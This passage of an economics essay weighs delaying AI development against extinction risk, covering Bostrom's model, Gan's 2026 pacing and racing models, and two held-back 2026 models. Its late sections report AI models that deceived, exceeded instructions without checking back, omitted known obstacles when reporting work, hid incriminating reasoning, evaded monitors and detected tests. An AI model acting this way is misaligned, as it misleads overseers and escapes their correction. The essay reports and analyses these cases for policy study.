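In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects most strongly to the omission of future generations. Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that they matter enormously, so Haggstrom was shocked that he published an analysis without them. Haggstrom calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after presenting them, and argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first.

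In reply to a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", in which rival ethical theories share influence over a decision. He also argued that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they were neutral between those citizens and everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but even a government that cares much less about future people than about present ones can consider extinction far worse than the deaths of those now alive.

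Even a small concern for future people can make the best launch date much later. A forum commenter suggested finding the date people would choose if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 20% a year, the selfish optimum is to launch after 7.3 years, at a 9.8% risk. Giving up a tenth of the 1,059 expected years allows a wait of about 15 years, which lowers the risk to 1.7%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so a person-affecting planner loses relatively little by waiting much longer than the model's optimal date.

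Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom says that P can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore as bad as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. A commenter pointed out that most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to the first, since the survivors could rebuild.

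Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that the second option leaves survivors and victims with very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to judge the two cases differently, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. Neither addresses the commenter's point about rebuilding, which applies equally to the lower risks in the later models.

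Some commenters also noted that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. This is true of the now-or-never version if their chance of success was above 3% and they did not discount. The timing version is less extreme, because a generation whose odds were improving quickly would have had a reason to wait.

### Objections about preferences

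Haggstrom argues that the model measures people's well-being when it should respect their preferences. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Someone who refuses purely because of how they value life-years must value the extra centuries at no more than about 1% of their present life. More likely, they also care about other things, such as what happens to everyone else.

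A forum commenter said, for example, that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but answered that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for elderly parents favours haste, and that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

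The reply about relatives works only for those already alive. Haggstrom points out that his concern for future generations has no place in the model. This is a gap even on a person-affecting view, because even if only existing people count, they may want humanity to outlive them. Another commenter doubted that many people feel this strongly, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when the question was put in its simplest form. Answers to one unqualified question are weak evidence for leaving the preference out of the model.

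Haggstrom also criticises the paper for saying nothing about consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. On the forum, Bostrom said that people can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds to a patient who then decides. But a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, including those who would have refused.

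Both Haggstrom and the commenter predicted that people would use the paper to support racing ahead, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. But some of the alarm overstates the results. Haggstrom mentions cases in which the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 95% risk. Without time preference, that happens when safety work makes no progress. If q stays at 1, a time preference rate (ρ) of even 1.5% makes never launching the best choice.

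### Objections about life extension

Several commenters called the 1,400 years arbitrary, but in the example without time preference, raising it to a million shortens the best delay only from 7.3 years to 7.2, because m₁ is already tiny. This contradicts one commenter's view that assuming a million years would make it best to launch immediately in all but extreme cases. But if success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be 12 years.

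The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life, which a commenter thought unlikely. If only half of the population did, the average gain would still be enormous, and the best delay would be about seven weeks longer. The calculation counts only total years, so it leaves out how unfair that outcome would be. It also treats every failure as immediate death. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a failed launch, which would raise the acceptable risk. Commenters feared that survivors could be enslaved or tortured, and that possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

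A more damaging complaint is that Bostrom assigns no probability to medicine extending lives without superintelligence, though he says this could postpone the best launch date considerably. If other medical progress doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay in the example would rise from 7.3 to 10.3 years.

Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. He was more hopeful that AI short of superintelligence would speed up this research, and gave that as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

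## Gan's 2026 models of pacing AI by the month

Bostrom's model has a single decision maker and an assumed timetable for safety research. In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published two papers in which safety depends on how AI companies use their computing power. In the first, a regulator limits both the danger and the delay. In the second, three companies race without a regulator. Gan measures time in months in both papers, because the period of danger lasts only 18 months at full speed.

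### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, which means controlling when systems above a given capability level arrive. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, with all computing power going to customers. Another would reserve 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would stop companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious would cap the existential risk each company incurs, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

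The 1% figure is based on a worked example from the AI Futures Project. In it, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The cap lowers that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, since 1 − e^(−0.51) is 40%, and three companies at 1% a month each would reach that total in 17 months. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It gives these numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

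Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants extra time for similar reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

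In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause but suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that this wait would add about 3.5 to 5 months to the time before AI outperforms experts. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

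### Safety knowledge

Gan (2026) turns the worked example into a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. At full speed, a company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so progress accelerates. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second takes three.

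Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the monthly hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

These are the state risk and step risk from the earlier models, measured by the month. A given advance in capability carries the same step risk however fast it is made. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

At the usual level of safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month. This growth rate serves as k, the rate of safety improvement. Eight months of research at this level halves every later hazard, and a year reduces it by 64%, compared with 20% in the main example used for Bostrom's model. Gan chose the rate, rather than measuring it, so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for the risk cap. Treating the cap as a 12-month pause is Gan's own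 assumption.

Adding computing power speeds up safety research less than proportionally. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety. Moving all computing power to safety research multiplies that share by 20, but the company learns only 2.7 times as fast.

### The value of a month

Suppose a company pauses capability research for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the state hazard of the current model. During the pause there is no step hazard, but the current model remains dangerous, which adds about w. Safety research meanwhile lowers every later hazard by a proportion k, which removes about kA. The value of the month, measured in cumulative hazard, is therefore

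kA − w

Gan credits this condition to Bostrom and to Damon Binder, who published a yearly rule in 2021. The condition contains no discount rate because it measures only the change in risk. Discounting matters when someone decides how large that change must be to justify waiting a month.

Gan's formulas give the following values at four points in a full-speed takeoff, if the company keeps doing the usual amount of safety research during the pause.

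| Months since the start | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of learning | Added by a month of waiting | Value of the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative at month 15.9. By then the company already has a dangerous model, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves its capability research budget into safety during the pause, the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, the value turns negative at month 14.8.

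The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AI can help with safety. Bostrom similarly advises building the system quickly and then pausing. In Gan's main scenario, however, a year-long pause does the most good at the start. If the company moves its capability budget into safety for that year, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. The best starting date moves to month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early also stops applying to later models. Even then, waiting until month 9 leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. The case for slowing down late therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models. Amodei's view of 2023 implies that they can sometimes learn very little.

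A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this way, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. This result holds only if step hazard doesn't depend on speed (ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model). If ζ is higher, catching up quickly adds to the danger.

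### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below 4.9% for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake.

Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the limit, so S has to reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. A company that devoted everything to safety would add 0.236 to S each month and need 17.2 months to reach that level. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the limit on delay.

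Gan's solution is for the company to spend a year on safety research alone, by which time its computing power has quadrupled. It can then follow the original development schedule using 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. At the assumed productivity it is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed.

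Customers get no services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of services, and 100% of the value of the first two years. The five-year figure is low because computing power doubles every six months, growing 1,024-fold over the period, so most of the value comes near the end. The discount rate affects the result far less than the choice between two years and five. Gan uses 3% a year, and repeating the calculation gives a five-year loss of about 12% with no discounting and 15% at a rate of 10%.

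If the regulator is sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a version that gives up fewer services is enough. The company spends only 7.5 months on safety alone, which reduces five-year services by 4.1%. This version also leaves an 8% risk if productivity is exactly as assumed, because the company does just enough research to stay within the limit.

If safety research is less productive, a company that slows down just enough to respect the hazard limit needs more time. The delay grows from 12 months to 25 if productivity is half what Gan assumes, and to 52 if it is a quarter. The disagreement between Amodei, who thinks a year or two would help greatly, and Lifland, who wants many years, could come largely from a fourfold difference in this one number. (They may also have different levels of risk in mind.)

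Rules that fix how companies use their computing power delay the takeoff by a predictable amount, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe is unpredictable. Gan tests a rule that reserves about 67% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety, which delays the takeoff by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend more time at every level of capability. A rule against using recent models for research, with a 21-month lag chosen to give the same one-year delay, would raise it by 16.8 points.

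The hazard limit provides less protection than one might infer from the 8%. A company could legally run the maximum hazard for all 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy is much safer because the hazard stays well below the limit until near the end. The policy also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of them stop applying as models improve, the policy works only when safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

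Gan repeated the calculations with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%. The minimum productivity stayed the same each time because Gan tightened the hazard limit in proportion. If the limit had stayed at 1.6% per company, a lower risk would have made it easier to meet.

All of this assumes that someone can measure the hazard. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under pressure might approve dangerous models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose an easier limit to check, which would let each company use at most 15% of its computing power for capability research. They estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay the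 rapid acceleration of AI research by a year.

### Why racing companies do not wait

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three companies into the same takeoff model. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each ends with a valuable business and a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

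If all three companies slowed from full speed enough to finish a month later, cumulative hazard would fall by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. Learning would lower it by about 0.11, while the extra time with dangerous models would raise it by about 0.03. The chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 73%.

A company that slows down alone for a month gets only a third of this reduction, or about 2.75%, because its rivals' models are as dangerous as before. It also loses 0.25% to discounting, at 3% a year, and 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. These losses add up to the same 2.75%, so the company stays at full speed. If all three companies slow down together, one of them still wins the prize, and they lose only the 0.25% from discounting. They would therefore keep slowing down until another month reduced the risk by only 0.25%, which stretches the takeoff to 69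 months.

In general, with N companies, a discount rate of r a month, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a contest in which a month's lead multiplies the odds by e^κ, companies race until the value of a month equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%. Discounting and the harm each company ignores account for only the 0.75%. The table shows the results under different motives.

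| What the companies respond to | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting only, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Discounting, while ignoring harm to rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting and the prize, while counting harm to rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
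| Discounting and the prize, while ignoring harm to rivals | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The contest and the ignored harm multiply each other's effects, so each one's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. Removing it when companies already count the harm to their rivals closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%.

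Gan got the 7.5% by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusting the contest in the model until they would choose to do so. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much companies care about winning. If they hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the model counts that as an effect of the prize too.

The results are also weaker if AI is less dangerous. When the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a month of delay removes only 1.7%, and the average share attributed to the contest falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, or the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the strength of the contest reproduces the assumed race. Lengthening the full-speed takeoff to 36 months does not reverse the main result, since a common rule would then stretch it to 84 months. But if safety research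 achieves nothing, slowing down adds danger at every speed, and even a common rule would not delay anything.

The 69-month figure should not be taken literally, because it depends on safety research halving the hazard every eight months throughout, a total reduction of about 380-fold, and on foreign competitors staying behind. If a common rule can delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best such rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

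Voluntary restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. If one company alone adopts the 69-month pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. If the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, companies would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%.

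### A company's impatience and society's

Racing companies behave like an industry that discounts at about 100% a year, although each discounts its own payoff at 3%. Making them more patient would hardly slow them down, because even a discount rate of zero would lower the hurdle only from about 8.3% to 7.5% a month. If they instead followed a common rule but discounted at 33% a year, like the average person in the experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, their hurdle would be 2.75% a month and they would still take 37 months.

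The common rule differs slightly from what society would choose because it maximises the companies' joint value, which leaves out what customers gain from AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The hurdle for delay derived earlier roughly indicates society's choice. For a very large prize, that hurdle is (ρ + h₀)(1 − P) a year in terms of catastrophe probability, or ρ + h₀ a year in terms of cumulative hazard.

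With pure time preference at 1% and a background extinction hazard of 0.1%, society should accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.09% of cumulative hazard. On a person-affecting view, with time preference at 1.5% and individual mortality at 2.5%, the hurdle is 0.33%. The companies' joint hurdle of 0.25% lies between the two, so society might want to go somewhat slower than the companies' joint rule on the first view and somewhat faster on the second. But neither view comes close to justifying the racing hurdle of 8.3%, or even the 1.7% in Gan's less dangerous scenario.

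### When the discount rate drops out

The companies' discount rate matters even less in the model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in July. Two companies develop their technology at a fixed speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only the leader's progress is dangerous. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk, and each keeps earning profits from what it has built.

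Suppose a company's profits are π a year (π no longer means Gan's prize share) and its discount rate is r. If its rival has stopped, stopping now is worth π/r. If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 4% but carries a 3% risk of a disaster that would wipe them all out, the company should continue, whether it discounts at 3% a year or 30%. The discount rate scales the gain and the loss equally, as it did in Jones's simple model.

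In Gan's model, the companies' payoffs come only at the end of the takeoff, so each month of delay postpones all of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn profits throughout. They also gain no safety knowledge by waiting, so they have no reason to pause and continue later.

The limits that Fudenberg and Koh derive for how far the technology goes also don't depend on the discount rate. Competing companies develop it at least as far as a monopolist would, since a rival's progress never weakens the incentive to improve and may strengthen it. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they go no further than the point at which a company would stop even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

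This reasoning fails if each company takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped. Both may then never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, and Larsen and Dean want companies to publish regular, independently checked accounts of how they use their computing power. But if each company also suspects that its rival might never stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. Each then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

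## Two models held back in 2026

The companies in Gan's model do not slow down unless a rule binds all of them. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily held back a finished model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April and released a model of the same class to the public in June.

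Neither company appears to have published a calculation weighing the benefits it postponed against the risk it avoided, though either may have made one privately. A rough calculation needs only a few assumptions, and a delay of about two months fits both cases.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after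 the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so some of OpenAI's safety work used extra computing power rather than time.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read.

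OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

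The benefit and the danger seem to have had the same source. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This is a kind of weighing, but without numbers.

Users had several other models during the delay. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week before the announcement. On 26 October it published safety documentation for another member of the 6.1 family, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol was also on sale before the next generation arrived. Users therefore lost only what GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to these models.

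GPT-6.2 Astra was released to paying individuals, businesses and universities on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives some idea of what users had been waiting for. It reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work and cost less than a third as much to run.

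It is harder to tell how much the wait improved safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new model. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet, and made the model refuse more high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to trick into answering them. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If it can detect tests, the similar scores are less reassuring.

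OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A rule like this sets the same risk threshold however large the model's benefits would be. Bostrom's calculations also produce a threshold, but it depends on the benefits, the discount rate and the speed of safety work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

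Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited six to ten weeks.

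Restricting access to a model gives up fewer benefits than withholding it completely, because some of the people who would gain most can use it straight away. It can also lower the risk without any change to the model, but only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

### The break-even for a two-month delay

Suppose a new model would raise consumption everywhere by 1%, and its developer holds it back for two months. The assumption is generous for a single model, since 1% of world consumption is well over half a trillion dollars a year. Each person loses 1% of their consumption for a sixth of a year, or 0.00167 years of consumption, which is about what they consume in 15 hours.

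Extinction would cost each person far more. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption, on Jones's figure for Americans. If welfare and population stay constant, losing the whole future costs 6/(ρ + h) years of consumption for each person now alive. The delay breaks even if it lowers the catastrophe probability P by

(0.01 × 1/6) ÷ (6/(ρ + h))

The table uses a background hazard h of 0.1%. In the last two rows, only people now alive count, so an individual mortality hazard of 2.5% replaces h.

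| Whose welfare counts | ρ | Future at stake, in years of present life | Break-even fall in P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present and future people | 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Present and future people | 1.5% | 62.5 | 1 in 225,000 |
| Present and future people | 3% | 32 | 1 in 116,000 |
| Only people now alive | 0 | 40 | 1 in 144,000 |
| Only people now alive | 3% | 18 | 1 in 65,000 |

All of these probabilities are tiny. Even in the bottom row, removing a 1 in 65,000 chance of extinction is worth giving up two months of a very useful model.

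Time preference has almost no effect on the value lost to the delay. At a ρ of 3%, a benefit that arrives two months late loses only 0.5% of its value. But raising ρ from zero to 3% makes the break-even 31 times larger, because it shrinks the future at stake from 1,000 years to 32.

Jones's figure for the value of a year of life is uncertain, particularly for the world as a whole. Halving it to three years of consumption would double every break-even in the table.

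The formula is the earlier hurdle for delay with a welfare ratio q of 1.0017, and it assumes that P is very small. If P is larger, waiting also has the advantage of postponing any catastrophe the release would cause, so everyone gets to live two more months. Two months of life are worth a full year of consumption, 600 times the loss from the delay. So if the release has more than about a 1 in 600 chance of killing everyone, waiting is worthwhile even if the model gets no safer. The same will be true two months later, so a model this dangerous should never come out unless someone makes it safer. The 1 in 600 limit doesn't depend on ρ.

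### Counting lives instead of consumption

If the model would help to cure diseases, it may be better to count lives than economic benefits. A model that cut the world's 170,000 daily deaths by 1% would save 1,700 people a day, so a two-month delay would mean about 103,000 more deaths, or one in 80,000 of the world's population. If only present lives count, and each counts equally, the delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 80,000.

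Here ρ cancels out if the people the model saves have as many years left as everyone else. But most people who die are old. If those saved would live another 10 years on average, and the whole population another 40, the break-even is about 1 in 320,000 with no time preference and 1 in 190,000 at a ρ of 3%. Time preference matters a little because it discounts the last decades of a long life more than the next ten years.

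If future people count too, extinction is a greater loss but the benefit stays the same (assuming saving someone's life doesn't affect how many children are born). If the saved people again have 40 years left, the break-even is 1 in 2 million at a ρ of zero, 1 in 200,000 at 1.5% and about 1 in 140,000 at 3%. These are close to the results for consumption, except at zero.

Cutting deaths by 1% within weeks of release would be an extraordinary achievement. More realistically, the model might speed up medical research, so that a two-month delay would bring new drugs two months late, perhaps ten years from now. The number of lives lost could be the same, but at a ρ of 3% each would count for 26% less. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists, and it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of scientific work, but nobody can convert a test score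 like that into a number of lives saved.

### Benefits, risks and time preference compared

Uncertainty about the benefits can easily matter more than a disagreement about ρ. The table shows how much the break-even changes when one input varies and the others keep their values from the consumption example.

| What varies | Range | Change in the break-even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra consumption from the model | 0.01% to 10% | 1,000-fold |
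| Time preference (ρ) | 0 to 3% | 31-fold |
| Whose welfare counts, at ρ = 0 | Everyone, or only people now alive | 25-fold |
| Whose welfare counts, at ρ = 3% | Everyone, or only people now alive | 1.8-fold |
| Background hazard (h), at ρ = 0 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10-fold |
| Background hazard (h), at ρ = 3% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3% |

The low end of the benefit range is plausible because users already had GPT-6 Astra in October. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added only a tenth as much as the example assumes, the break-even at a ρ of 1.5% falls from 1 in 225,000 to 1 in 2.25 million.

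The top of the range may be too low if one model helps to build the next. Suppose holding back a release postpones all later AI progress by two months, including an eventual tenfold rise in welfare. With a 5% risk and a ρ of 1%, the hurdle for a year's delay was 0.94 percentage points. The hurdle for two months would be about a sixth of that, or roughly 1 in 640, compared with 1 in 330,000 for a model that adds 1% to consumption. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so this possibility deserves some weight. But OpenAI was using the model internally before its release, and a company can delay a public launch without slowing its own research much if it already uses the model internally. Stopping a training run, as OpenAI did in the summer, is more likely to postpone later progress.

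The amount of risk that the delay removes is even more uncertain. If safety work proceeds at the rate Gan assumes, it removes about a sixth of the risk in two months. At that rate, delaying the model that adds 1% to consumption is worthwhile on every row of the first table if P is above about 1 in 10,000, and on no row if P is below about 1 in 570,000. The answer depends on ρ or on whose welfare counts only when P is between those limits.

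People can ignore the argument about discounting if they think the chance that an ordinary new model ends humanity is one in a billion, in which case they can release it, or one in a thousand, in which case they should wait. Reasonable people's estimates differ by at least that much. Deception and a habit of exceeding instructions are warning signs, but no one can tell from them whether the chance for GPT-6.1 Astra was nearer to one in a thousand or one in a billion.

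The fall in P also depends on what the company releases instead. After the seven-week delay, OpenAI released a newer model rather than a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model may be better behaved but also more capable. If the extra capability adds more danger than the safety work removes, P rises during the delay. An unreleased model in a company's own data centre can also cause harm. Explaining the decision, Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the shelving, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a requirement could lower risks that delaying a public launch does not.

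### Smaller catastrophes and recovered benefits

Most of ρ's influence so far comes from assuming that the catastrophe is extinction. Suppose instead that it kills a tenth of the world's population and that the population then recovers. With no time preference, the loss is equivalent to four years of life for each person now alive, instead of 1,000, and the break-even for the 1% model rises from 1 in 3.6 million to about 1 in 14,000. At a ρ of 3%, it is about 1 in 6,500. Raising ρ from zero to 3% now changes the break-even only 2.2-fold, because the people killed would otherwise have died within decades.

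Both companies had more immediate worries than extinction, and for some of these the discount rate hardly matters. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would cost 1% of one year's world consumption and kill no one. That is six times what people lose by waiting two months for a model that adds 1% to consumption. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such attacks by about 17 percentage points or more, which is a large reduction to achieve in two months. If the model adds only 0.01% to consumption, a reduction of about 0.17 percentage points is enough. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview also changes the comparison, because it keeps part of the benefit while defenders use the model.

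Delaying a model only postpones some of its benefits. A company that wanted GPT-6.1 Astra to redesign its website in October could have GPT-6.2 Astra do it in November, perhaps better and more cheaply. The company goes without the new website for a few weeks, but if the site is for an event next summer, it loses almost nothing. Even at Nordhaus's 5.5% consumption discount rate, finishing a project two months late lowers its value by only 0.9%. If half of the model's benefits are of this kind, the loss from the delay is roughly halved, and so is the break-even. But a later release cannot undo the deaths that the model would have prevented during the two months.
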